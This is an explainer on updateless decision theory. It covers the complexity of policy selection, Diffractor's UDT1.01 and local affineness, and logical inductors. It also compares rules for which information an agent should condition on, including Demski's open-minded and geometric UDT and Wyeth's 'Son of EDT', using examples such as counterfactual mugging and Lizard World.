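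The same construction works for one updateless agent and a predictor. Omega shows the agent one square, predicts which tile the agent would have chosen for another, and fines the agent if the two choices clash. The agent's policy is a tiling of the floor, and finding the best policy is as hard as solving the puzzle. Without the prediction, Omega could only score each choice separately, and the agent could wait to see its square before choosing the best tile for it.

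Dibangoye, Buffet and Simonin report in *Structural Results for Cooperative Decentralized Control Models* that finding a joint plan generally remains intractable even if the plan only has to be approximately the best. They also report that the complexity falls from NEXP to NP if the agents affect each other only through their rewards and are otherwise fully independent.

Forgetting makes planning hard even when running time is measured against the size of the whole tree of histories. Koller and Megiddo proved in 1992 that a player who forgets nothing can find the best strategy in time polynomial in the size of this tree. Tewolde and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard for a player who forgets, even if no history has more than three moves and the player can't tell any of its decisions apart. No efficient method can get as close as one likes to the best value in such problems either,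 unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly.

The absent-minded driver's formula, 4p − 3p², shows why. The driver's probability of continuing, p, appears more than once in the same history, so it gets multiplied by itself. Tewolde and colleagues show that any polynomial, in any number of variables, is the expected utility of some game with forgetting. Finding the best plan for such games therefore includes the general problem of maximizing a polynomial, which is hard because a polynomial can have many separate peaks.

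According to Tewolde and colleagues, *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) determined how hard it is to decide whether a player who forgets can reach a given expected utility. It is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real-number solution.

In practice, people settle for a strategy that no small adjustment would noticeably improve, even if it isn't the best one. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 61 test problems and compares methods for finding such strategies. Regret matching, which shifts probability towards acts that would have done better so far, consistently beat the usual methods of climbing towards higher utility, often by orders of magnitude. But a strategy that no small adjustment would noticeably improve can still be the worst one available,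 as is Dorothea's policy of staying silent 36% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma with simulations.

### Working out a plan is a way of finding things out

These results concern agents that know exactly how their environment works. While choosing its policy, a real agent would also have to estimate how predictors respond to it. In the UDT1.01 sequence, Diffractor argues that this makes it impossible to plan for everything in advance.

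The argument relies on a broad definition of an observation as any data that affects what the agent does. An observation is plannable if the agent could decide in advance how to respond to it, as the commuter could with the dark sky. It is unplanned if the agent's policy includes no response to it and the agent just reacts.

Many unplanned observations come from the agent's own calculations. To compare policies, it may need to work out tomorrow's chance of rain, or how much its conduct in wartime affects the chance that war breaks out. If these numbers had come out differently, it would have chosen another policy, so by Diffractor's definition it has observed them. But it couldn't have used its policy to decide how to respond to them, because it needed them to choose the policy.

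The agent could try to include the results of its calculations in its policy. If each observation in the ten-step problem comes with an estimate that can take ten values, each step has 20 possibilities instead of two, and the number of decision points rises from 1,023 to about 540 billion. The agent has to do further calculations to choose a policy for this larger tree, and the tree doesn't include their results.

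Diffractor therefore concludes that an agent has to learn to be updateless. It should first find out what kind of world it is in and what sort of predictors that world contains. It can then make plans that take other branches into account, including branches it will never be in.

### The local affineness assumption

An agent can't learn to do well in every possible world. Suppose it wants to learn which strings of 20 binary digits have some unknown property. If any set of strings could be the set with that property, checking half of the roughly one million strings gives it no information about the other half. It can generalize only if it assumes the property follows a pattern. Diffractor thinks attempts to turn UDT into a practical algorithm stalled because people hadn't made a comparable assumption about how the world responds to policies.

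Diffractor proposes an assumption called local affineness, which all-or-nothing rewards violate. It requires each prescription's influence on an event to be the same whatever the rest of the policy prescribes. For example, if being honest with one lender raises the chance of a loan by three percentage points, it must do so no matter how the agent would treat anyone else.

With this assumption, the agent can describe its world by listing how each situation influences every other, without a separate entry for every policy. In *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, Diffractor proposes shortening the description further by recording only how an act in each situation affects expected utility, without tracing the effect through every other situation. For instance, an agent might learn that it does better on average by never revealing secrets, without knowing which situations this helps in. The counts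 below are approximate.

| What the agent assumes | Numbers needed to describe the world | Two acts, two observations, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | m<sup>n+1</sup> × k<sup>m<sup>n</sup></sup> | 4 × 10<sup>311</sup> |
| Local affineness | k × m<sup>2n</sup> | 2 million |
| It needs only the effects on its expected utility | k × m<sup>n</sup> | 2,000 |

Even the smallest of these counts is exponential in the number of steps. Grouping similar situations could reduce it to a polynomial, but Diffractor has no principled way to group them.

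Even if the true environment doesn't satisfy the assumption, the agent can often use the assumption as an approximation. A short enough piece of a curve looks straight. Similarly, an agent with a good idea of how it will normally behave can treat the effects of small departures from that behaviour as fixed.

Local affineness doesn't guarantee that the agent can choose each act separately, as Diffractor shows with a game. The agent can take a safe 0.5, or fight a monster and get 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with the same probability, p, as the agent has of choosing to fight. Expected utility is then

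0.5 × (1 − p) + p × (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

The expected payoff is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 0.5625. The chance of a fight and the chance that the monster is ready both change in proportion to p, so the game satisfies the assumption. But the payoff depends on the product of these chances, so whether fighting a little more often would help depends on how often the agent already fights.

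Diffractor proposes looking for a good policy instead of the best one. The agent estimates how it usually behaves, works out which act would raise expected utility if taken slightly more often, and takes that act. In the game, it fights if it expects to fight less than a quarter of the time, and otherwise plays safe. If its predictions of its own behaviour are accurate over time, its predicted and actual rates of fighting will both settle near 1/4. In larger problems it may settle on a policy that no small change improves, though a very different policy would be better.

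### What UDT1.01 does at each history

The algorithm uses different beliefs to weigh different kinds of effect. It weighs ordinary effects on the future using the agent's current beliefs, and retroactive effects using the beliefs of the past self that expected the later choice to affect it. It weighs cross-branch effects using the beliefs of the latest past self that didn't yet know which branch would occur. In the counterfactual mugging, this is the agent just before the toss, so the algorithm pays. It also corrects for mistakes that an earlier self expected the later one to make by overlooking the special power of early commitments.

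Diffractor picks the latest suitable self because an earlier one would have wanted to wait for more information, while a later one would have seen how the coin landed and stopped caring about the other branch. A self in another branch can't bind the agent, because it isn't part of the agent's past.

The agent gives some weight to its earlier selves' plans, but it can override them. Suppose it once made a promise in order to save one life, and keeping the promise would now endanger the world. UDT1.01 breaks the promise, unless it can find a way to keep it that does less harm than the loss of one life. This limits the harm from early mistakes, provided that the agent's estimated influence on its early selves isn't too large.

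Diffractor reports a proof that UDT1.01 is the best small improvement to any policy. If an agent starts running a different algorithm at a certain history with a small probability, then under the proof's assumptions, no other algorithm raises expected utility more than UDT1.01 does. This holds whatever the agent was doing before, so an agent that kept making the best small change would end up running only UDT1.01. It doesn't follow that the resulting policy is the best overall.

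Diffractor calls the assumptions behind this proof worryingly strong. The sequence was planned as ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but only five had appeared by December 2025.

*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* examines a related assumption, that an agent can put off a decision because its later self will know more and should choose at least as well. This is usually true, but it requires that committing to an act today is worth no more than keeping that act available for tomorrow. Suppose a seller will lower his price if a buyer signs a pledge today not to pay more than $50, but he can't predict that she would refuse to pay more tomorrow. She then does better by signing now than by waiting. The assumption also fails if the agent expects its later estimates to be wrong in a predictable way.

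### Asking an earlier self

Nesov's agent had never heard of Omega's game before the toss, so its earlier self had no view about whether to pay. An agent using UDT1.01 has to work out what its earlier self would have thought if asked. Diffractor wanted to use a logical inductor for this. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which simulated traders bet on them, and traders that bet badly lose influence.

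An ordinary logical inductor can't answer questions about its past beliefs one at a time. A trader's bet on one statement may depend on the price of any other, so the inductor has to calculate all its prices together. On any given day it also has prices for only a limited number of statements, while an agent may need to ask about exponentially many situations.

Diffractor solves this by arranging the statements in a hotel with infinitely many floors, with longer statements on higher floors. Traders carry money upstairs and bet on each floor, but they can see only the prices on that floor and the ones below. Each price therefore depends on only finitely many others, so the agent can later calculate what the price of a long statement would have been on an earlier day.

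Some problems remain. Traders can no longer use the expected price of a long statement to correct a short one, which breaks an argument Diffractor wanted to use to show that an agent would choose UDT1.01. Traders can also push an estimate of influence to an extreme value while risking very little money, and exaggerated estimates tie an agent to bad early plans. Diffractor thinks an auction might fix the second problem, because bidders would have to put up real money to claim that a situation matters, but the details are unsolved.

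Beliefs about situations in the very distant future will be poor in any case. A trader that bets on such situations has to wait a very long time to get its money back, and in the meantime it can't use that money to correct other prices. Diffractor therefore wants estimated influence to shrink with distance in time, so that an agent far in the future can ignore its earliest selves and consult a more recent one.

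### Is updating only an approximation?

In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski's imagined critic accepts that an agent that can't store all its possible future beliefs may have to update. If those beliefs take 1,000 bits to write down, there are up to 2<sup>1,000</sup> possibilities, too many for the agent to prepare a response to each. Adopting the new beliefs when they arrive takes fewer resources, so the critic sees updating as a practical substitute for the ideal, which is still to choose the best policy under the prior.

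Similarly, nobody can calculate the perfect move in most chess positions, but a move that throws away a win is still a mistake. Perfect planning is also PSPACE-complete for an updateful agent that sees the state of the world imperfectly, so the complexity results aren't a reason to prefer updateful agents. These results describe the worst case, whereas an agent in the counterfactual mugging only has to compare two policies.

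The chess comparison fails because a chess player can revise her plan as she thinks. She drops a plan when she finds a flaw in it, so more thinking brings her closer to perfect play. An agent that fixes its policy at the start chooses it when it has done the least thinking, and if it never reconsiders, later thought can't correct the choice. A finite agent that strictly follows the updateless rule may therefore end up further from the best policy than one that sometimes breaks it. This shows that an agent can't approximate the ideal just by applying the same rule to cruder beliefs, though the ideal itself may still be right.

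A more basic difficulty is that the ideal agent may be impossible. Standard theories of rational choice assume that an agent knows the result of every relevant calculation. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, argue that this assumption is unrealistic when planning is intractable, and contradictory when the environment contains a description of the agent. Suppose a machine runs a copy of the agent to predict whether it will press a button, and pays the agent for doing the opposite. An agent that knew the result of every calculation would know the prediction and do the opposite, making the prediction false. No amount of computing power removes this problem, which affects both updateful and updateless ideals.

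The critic also defends the ideal on the grounds that dynamic inconsistency gives an updateful agent a reason to rewrite itself as an updateless one. Demski replies that nobody had proved that an updateless agent would want to stay as it is. An agent with a broad prior starts out so ignorant that it might well rewrite itself, and if people can see that UDT has trouble learning, the agent can see it too. The following year, Demski and colleagues sketched basic proofs that agents using several versions of UDT would keep their decision rule under certain conditions.

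Demski's main objection to treating UDT as the ideal applies even with unlimited computing power. He supposes that we have a working UDT machine, know exactly what people value, and only have to give the machine a prior. A critic says it should be our own prior, but we don't know precisely what that is. Suppose we have narrowed it down to two candidates, and a machine that gives each a weight of one half would cause a catastrophe by the standards of the correct one. The critic agrees that the machine should then find out which prior is correct and update on the answer. Demski concludes that an agent should sometimes update even when it has enough computing power not to.

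## Which information should an agent condition on?

An agent that always updates refuses to pay Omega, and an agent that never updates can keep giving weight to worlds it knows it isn't in. Several people have therefore proposed that an agent update on some information but not the rest. There are very many possible rules for doing this, since an agent that might learn three facts could exclude any combination of them, which already gives eight. Martín Soto, whose criticism about learning Yudkowsky answered, argued in 2024 that no rule of this kind is right for every agent.

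### Soto's regress

According to Soto, an agent that takes in all the information and then decides which of it to use faces a dilemma. If that decision depends on the information, the agent's acts already depend on it too, and others can exploit this. If the decision doesn't depend on the information, the agent is updateless. Adding another procedure to choose how the agent makes this decision would lead to the same dilemma.

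Soto mainly has conflicts in mind. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If a driver will swerve once she learns that her opponent won't, she loses to anyone who has openly committed to driving straight. So each driver has a reason to commit before learning anything about the other, and if both do, they crash. Decision theorists call this a commitment race.

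In the lamp problem, following the lamp's signal is worth 8.16, and taking act *a* whatever the colour is worth 6. If a predictor gives an extra 3 to agents that would take *a* whatever the colour, ignoring the lamp is worth 9. If a sign shows whether the predictor is present, an agent that follows the lamp only when she is absent gets the better result either way. But another predictor could punish agents for heeding the sign, and for any other rule for using information, there is a possible predictor that would punish agents for following it.

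However, learning the information does no harm by itself. Omega's reward depends on whether the mugged agent pays, not on whether it has looked at the coin. Heeding the sign is also safe unless somebody punishes agents for doing so. Whether somebody does is a question about the world, which an agent without a sign can answer from its prior. If it assigns the predictor a probability of q, ignoring the lamp is worth 6 + 3q, so it should follow the lamp when q is below 0.72.

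Soto accepts that a prior determines which information an agent should condition on, but he argues that nothing else does, so agents with different priors will choose differently. In a comment on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017), he adds that an agent could know the right choice in general only if it had already thought about it at length, and so had updated, or if it had been lucky with its prior.

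Demski replied that an agent facing many decisions can have some of each benefit. In an example from a footnote in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Omega will ask an agent with $500 for $100 five times, all based on one coin toss. The agent maximizes the product of its final wealth on heads and on tails. Paying twice leaves $20,500 on heads and $300 on tails, for a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times gives 6.10 million, never paying gives 0.25 million, and always paying gives zero, so the agent pays twice and then stops.

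Demski uses the product to represent a bargain between the two branches, which means assuming that each branch gets nothing if they fail to agree. If failing to agree instead meant refusing to pay, the tails branch would have $500 without a bargain and any payment would leave it worse off, so the agent would never pay. The compromise also does worse by the usual standard of expected wealth, which is $10,400 if the agent pays twice and $25,250 if it always pays.

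Soto answered that the choice is as sharp as ever in each single decision. Demski saw no conflict between that and his own claim, and there doesn't seem to be one. The agent still needs a way to tell how to treat each decision or fact.

### Computations but not observations

One of Soto's readers proposed that an agent update on its own calculations but not on its observations. The agent ranks policies using a fixed prior over possible universes, and corrects the ranking whenever it works out a mathematical fact. The reader argued that such an agent never has to avoid thinking clearly, so commitment races should end reasonably, and that it can still cooperate in the predictor problems likely to arise in practice. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* similarly held that an agent should rely on its prior about physics but learn about logic.

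This agent pays Omega after an ordinary coin toss but refuses if Omega uses a digit of π that the agent has already calculated. The reader accepted that loss, doubting that such cases are common, and suggested that an agent expecting one could bind itself in advance. But this suggestion weakens the reason for the proposal, because before the agent calculates the digit, it gives odd and even equal probability and expects to gain $4,950 by paying. It would therefore do better to bind itself or not calculate the digit.

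The main objection is that no sharp line separates the two kinds of information. Soto cites the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that there is no clear boundary between truths of logic and truths of experience. The reader replied that the boundary is clear for any given agent, since some facts come through its senses and others from its internal calculations. But by that definition, an agent with a calculator on its desk observes the digit of π, while an agent with the same calculator built in computes it, so the two would treat Omega differently for no apparent reason.

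Another reader based the distinction on subject matter. A mathematical question has only one possible answer, which enough computing power would reveal, whereas several physical worlds are possible and only observation can tell them apart. The two kinds of fact do differ in this way, but one piece of evidence can bear on both. The agent can learn from the calculator's display both about π and about whether the calculator works. Diffractor's unplanned observations make the distinction even less clear, because they include calculations about how the physical world would respond to a policy.

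The proposal also leaves the Lizard World problem unchanged. An agent learns that it lives on Earth by looking around, so the lizards who reward updateful behaviour keep their full prior weight.

### Everything, after a delay

An agent could instead update on everything, but late. Demski described a version of this in 2017 for logical inductors, the simulated betting markets that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. The agent runs the market briefly and uses its early prices to choose a policy, which specifies how to act on the prices the market will reach after running much longer. If the long run takes n steps, the short one might take log(n), which is about 20 steps when n is a million and the logarithm is base 2.

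In 2024 Demski stated two general conditions. Let P<sub>t</sub> be the agent's prior conditionalized on everything observed up to time t. Under Eventual Learning, the agent follows UDT at each time t with P<sub>f(t)</sub> in place of its prior, where f(t) increases without bound. Under Learning-UDT, for every n there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximize expected utility under P<sub>n</sub>.

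Learning-UDT is more demanding than Eventual Learning. An agent that satisfies it must eventually agree with all of P<sub>0</sub>, P<sub>1</sub>, P<sub>2</sub>, and so on at once, so it also satisfies Eventual Learning from some point on, for some slow enough f. An agent that satisfies only Eventual Learning may act against its original prior forever. Neither condition sets a speed, so a fully updateful agent, with f(t) = t, also counts as an eventual learner.

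Demski's reason is that an agent has to learn what problem it faces before any decision theory can help. With a delay, the agent eventually conditions on every fact, but not yet on the most recent ones. Demski uses Eventual Learning mainly to show what UDT lacks, and doesn't insist that rational agents must satisfy it.

An agent might always rank policies by the beliefs it held ten weeks earlier. Suppose Omega tosses a fair coin once, in week 1, it lands tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100 every week because of that result. In weeks 1 to 10, the agent uses its beliefs from before the toss, so it pays. In week 11, it uses its beliefs from week 1, when it already knew the coin had landed tails, so it stops. By then it has lost $1,000. If the coin had landed heads, it would have received $100,000.

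If Omega tosses a fresh coin each week, the agent always judges its choice from the standpoint it had before the current toss, and it pays every time the coin lands tails. The table gives undiscounted totals for 52 weeks. The expected gains are based on the agent's beliefs before the first toss.

| Standpoint | Lost in the year if the one coin lands tails | Expected gain with one coin | Expected gain with fresh coins |
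|---|---|---|---|
| Original prior | $5,200 | $257,400 | $257,400 |
| Beliefs of ten weeks ago | $1,000 | $49,500 | $257,400 |
| Current beliefs | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The delay doesn't stop the agent from learning about the coins either. In the earlier example, where a fair coin and a two-tailed one start out equally likely, the agent stops paying after six tails in a row, just as a fully updateless agent does. Updating on the earlier tosses doesn't change its choice, because it multiplies the possible gain and loss by the same number.

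However, the ten-week agent has a strong motive to bind itself to keep paying. In week 5 it still ranks plans by its beliefs from before the toss, and by those beliefs, paying for the last 42 weeks of the year is worth 42 × $4,950 = $207,900. If a contract can force it to keep paying, and Omega's predictions take such contracts into account, the agent will sign and will still have to pay after it updates.

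Choosing the delay is also a problem. If Omega reports the result and waits eleven weeks before asking for money, the ten-week agent refuses. Demski gives a case that requires a far longer delay. A designer inspects an agent's code and runs it only if it would plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. It can see the benefit of planting them only if it chooses its policy using beliefs early enough to leave open whether it exists. An agent that starts out with facts about itself or with sense data may have no such beliefs.

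A slower f covers more cases of this kind, but Demski points out that the agent must then take crazier possibilities seriously, and the proposal includes no rule for where to stop. The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested using still earlier beliefs to decide how to use the early ones. Soto replied that each added layer protects better against learning too much but leaves more of the choice to beliefs that are likely to be silly. Another commenter, Stuart Armstrong, suggested that the agent look for muggings at the very start and decide immediately what to do about them. Demski answered that the agent's initial beliefs would be too poor to recognize one. He also doubts that facts divide neatly into those to ignore and those to update on, and thinks it is better to ask how the agent should react to each.

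### Evidence about the prior itself

People commit to plans without having thought of everything. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and SMK, 2023), an agent revises its prior when it becomes aware of a possibility it had not thought of, then re-evaluates its plan using the revised prior. The original idea also allowed revision through philosophical reflection on how to set a prior. If an agent that had never imagined Omega heard of the game, it would add Omega and the coin to its prior. If the revised prior gives heads a probability of one half, as though the agent had thought of the game before the toss, the agent pays Omega.

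Under this rule, the agent still doesn't condition on ordinary observations. It already knew that a coin can land tails, so seeing tails doesn't make it aware of anything new. Similarly, an agent that has always given the lizards some probability can't ignore them just because it finds itself on Earth.

LessWrong's wiki entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2026) uses the name more broadly, for any theory that lets an agent change its probabilities in some ways without fully updating on evidence. Demski argues for such changes with the example of a UDT machine whose makers have narrowed the right prior down to two candidates. Even his imagined critic agrees that the machine should find out which candidate is right and then use only that prior.

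Demski then argues that people are in the same position as the machine. They too are still working out which prior to use, so they should also let what they learn correct it. The critic had assumed that people know their own prior and only need to copy it into the machine. Demski adds that the uncertainty about the prior is really about which beliefs a person would endorse, rather than which beliefs she has.

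One of Demski's readers doubted that the machine needs to update at all. Suppose one envelope holds $100, the other leads to a loss of $10,000, and a long calculation reveals which is which. Picking an envelope at random is worth −$4,950 on average, and leaving both closed is worth nothing. Calculating first and then opening the envelope with the $100 is worth $100. An updateless machine with time to calculate will adopt that policy, and it could treat the two priors in the same way.

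Demski's answer uses the nosy hypotheses from the rainbows and puppies example, which value what happens in other possible worlds as well as their own. If one candidate prior comes with a nosy hypothesis, the machine may sacrifice the correct prior's worlds to it even after learning which prior is correct. The argument for updating on the prior therefore applies only where one branch affects another or values extend across branches, and the reader is right about separable problems.

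A more serious objection is that nobody has said which evidence bears on whether a prior is correct. If a single coin toss counts, the agent updates on tails and refuses Omega. Demski gives a hint for coins when he calls a toss fair if it fits naturally into a long series of tosses that come up heads about half the time, with no other pattern that he could exploit. By this standard, one tails wouldn't count against a prior of one half, but a thousand in a row would. Lizard World doesn't belong to any such series, so the standard is little help in deciding how much weight the lizards should have.

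Soto raises the regress again here, since a predictor could punish agents for updating on which beliefs they endorse, just as it could for updating on anything else. Demski is willing to assume that no predictor does this, provided that the resulting theory still gives fairly sensible results if one does.

### Whatever bears on what the agent values

Demski's *Geometric UDT* gives facts about value special treatment. The designer divides the prior into hypotheses H<sub>1</sub>, H<sub>2</sub> and so on, each a different view of what is worth having. An updateful policy, π<sub>0</sub>, serves as the fallback. The agent then chooses the policy π that maximizes the product of the gains over the fallback,

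∏<sub>i</sub> (E[U | H<sub>i</sub>, π] − E[U | H<sub>i</sub>, π<sub>0</sub>])

This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing the benefits of an agreement. Demski also considers raising each factor to the power of the hypothesis's probability. A reader pointed out that the product of two losses is positive, so the rule must exclude policies that do worse than the fallback under any hypothesis.

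In the example with nosy values, people value either rainbows or puppies, and value them in both worlds. The fallback is to make whatever people turn out to value, which yields 100 if they value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies. Always making rainbows yields 200 if they value rainbows but 0 if they value puppies. The rule excludes this policy because it does worse than the fallback if people value puppies. Every policy that makes more rainbows than the fallback makes fewer puppies, so the agent keeps to the fallback. Its expected utility is 95, compared with 100 for always making rainbows, but it avoids the possibility of yielding 0.

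The agent can sometimes improve on the fallback. Suppose puppies were three times as easy to make in the rainbow world, and rainbows three times as easy to make in the puppy world. Making what people *don't* value would then yield 300 if they value rainbows and 270 if they value puppies, because the total under each hypothesis includes what happens in the other world. Geometric UDT would take this gain, which an updateful machine would miss.

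Demski describes the result as UDT with a "fair" prior in place of the honest one. In the original example, a prior that gave rainbows about 47% instead of 50% would make the fallback as good as any other policy. He says he is reasoning as statisticians do when they assume a true value and look for guarantees about it. If people have true values, this policy serves them at least as well as an updateful machine would, whatever those values are.

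Whether the agent pays Omega depends on how the designer divides the prior. If heads and tails fall under the same hypothesis, Geometric UDT treats the toss as ordinary UDT does, and the agent pays. If they fall under separate hypotheses, the rule forbids paying, because under the tails hypothesis the agent would lose $100 and gain nothing. Even with separate hypotheses, the agent would pay in the two-sided mugging, where paying leaves it $9,900 better off whichever way the coin lands.

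In 2026 Demski generalized this into a partition of the possible worlds that represents the agent's moral uncertainty, meaning its uncertainty about what to care about. The agent must choose a policy that no other policy can improve on for some cells of the partition without doing worse for another. The agent is fully updateless if the partition has a single cell, and its correct behaviour becomes fully updateful if the partition is fine enough.

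Different partitions would explain why sensible agents disagree about the mugging, but an agent still has to choose a partition. To decide whether to update on the coin, she must now decide whether it bears on what she cares about, which the theory doesn't specify.

The partition offers only limited help against the lizards. If Earth and Lizard World share a cell, the agent weighs them by its prior, and a large enough reward makes it refuse to pay Omega. If they have separate cells, the agent still refuses. The updateful fallback refuses to pay, and the lizards reward refusal. Paying would therefore gain $4,950 in the Earth cell but lose the lizards' reward in the other, leaving that cell worse off than under the fallback. Separate cells do protect Earth from lizards that reward other behavior, because the agent's expected outcome on Earth can't be worse than under the fallback.

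*Geometric UDT* also acknowledges a technical failure. If the value of one hypothesis is exactly the negative of another's, neither can gain over the fallback without the other losing. The product is therefore zero for every permitted policy, and the agent is indifferent between the fallback and improvements that would help all the other hypotheses. If every hypothesis has such an opposite, as may happen when machine learning supplies a very broad set of hypotheses, no improvements exist. Demski suggests requiring agreement only within a large enough coalition of hypotheses, but hasn't worked this out.

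### Nothing, with a restricted prior

An agent could also stay fully updateless but start with a prior that rules out unlimited cross-branch effects. The exact requirement is that UDT's decisions under this prior satisfy Learning-UDT. The agent's actions in one branch may still matter in another for a while, but not forever. Diffractor's assumption of local affineness is a different restriction with a similar purpose. It assumes that each act has the same influence whatever the rest of the policy prescribes.

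Demski compares this to a common assumption in learning theory, that the environment contains no deadly traps. Theorists know the real world has traps, but they set them aside in order to study learning, because an agent that might step into one at any moment can't safely explore. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* suggests that limited agents may satisfy the restriction automatically. A cross-branch effect matters to an agent only if the agent believes that a prediction matches its behaviour, and a finite agent can hold only finitely many specific beliefs of that kind at once.

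The imagined critic in Demski's essay replies that reality doesn't have to respect the restriction, so the proposal advises agents to be deluded. The mugging repeated on one coin illustrates this objection. Suppose an agent's prior allows what happens on heads to depend on only the first ten requests after tails. The agent then pays ten times and stops, as the ten-week agent does. But it stops because it is sure that Omega's offer has run out, although Omega is honest and has said that the offer lasts forever. Demski concedes that reality permits such offers.

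In exchange, the agent keeps UDT's main advantage. It always ranks plans by the same prior, so it seems to have no reason to bind itself. Theorists who tried to prove such results about agents that act only on proofs ran into Löb's theorem, which limits how far a proof system can prove its own reliability. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that agents that reason with probabilities avoid this obstacle, and they sketch positive results for several versions of UDT.

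One important assumption behind these results is that a decision about how to program an agent and the agent's own later decision are correlated with the same things. One of Demski's readers challenged this with the example of a person deciding whether to program an AI to do something, and the AI deciding a thousand years later whether to do it. The person's decision may be correlated with those of other people, and the AI's with those of other advanced AIs. The person could then have reason to distrust choices the AI makes because of what similar AIs will do. Demski replied that a proof would have to assume that the correlations are the same. He thought the assumption reasonable for a theory of this kind, but the reader would not rely on it in practice.

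### Everything known now, for the future only

In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Wyeth proposes that the agent condition on everything it now knows and then choose a policy for the future. The agent compares policies as an evidential decision theorist would, so Wyeth calls the result "Son of EDT", after the successor that an evidential agent would build for itself.

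Wyeth's agent refuses to pay Omega if it first hears of the game after the toss. If every weekly mugging depends on the same coin toss, it therefore never pays and can expect to gain nothing over a year, while a fully updateless agent can expect $257,400. If Omega uses a new coin each week, Wyeth's agent refuses in the first week, but commits to paying from then on once it knows that Omega will return with a new coin. It can then expect to gain 51 × $4,950 = $252,450 over the year, compared with $257,400 for the updateless agent.

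Wyeth doesn't see the loss as a defect. Some updateless theorists might answer that an agent should care about all mathematically possible worlds, including the one where the coin landed heads. Wyeth sees no direct reason to believe such worlds are real, and regards them as something agents reason about to succeed in the one real universe. He also expects agents that care only about this universe to outcompete those that don't.

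This agent benefits from predictors only by binding itself, so the proposal depends on when it can do so. One danger is that it rewrites itself as soon as it is created. Wyeth hopes that it would first have to do a good deal of mathematics, and so would know more by the time it rewrote itself. He also blames the danger on whoever lets a new agent modify itself irreversibly.

He admits the proposal isn't a clean theory. An evidential agent wants to replace itself, its replacement might do the same, and a series of increasingly obscure changes could produce a policy that nobody understands. He suspects people could still work out what such an agent would do in the cases that matter most, but accepts that there may be no single useful theory that covers everything.

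### Four tests

The table applies four tests to these criteria, with ordinary UDT and ordinary updating for comparison:

- **Mugging:** does the agent pay if it hears of Omega's game for the first time just after the coin has landed tails?
- **Lizards:** once it knows that it is on Earth, does it choose as it would if the lizards had never made their offer?
- **Binding:** is it free of any motive to bind itself in advance?
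- **Specified:** does the criterion settle what to do, given a prior and a description of the problem?

| Criterion | Mugging | Lizards | Binding | Specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update on nothing (UDT) | Yes | No | Yes, under some assumptions | Yes |
| Update on everything at once | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Update on computations only | Yes for a coin, no for a digit it has calculated | No | Not for mathematical facts | No, the line is unclear |
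| Update on everything after a delay | Yes | Yes, after the delay | No | Only once someone chooses the delay |
| Update on evidence about the prior | Yes, if the toss isn't such evidence | Only if it decides their prior weight was a mistake | No, if it expects to revise its prior | No |
| Update on what bears on its values | Only if heads and tails share a cell | No | Yes, judged by the "fair" prior | Only once someone chooses the partition |
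| Restrict the prior | Yes | Eventually | Yes, under the same assumptions as UDT | No, nobody has constructed the prior |
| Use current knowledge, for the future only | No | Yes, unless it bound itself before it knew | No | Only once someone settles when it can bind itself |
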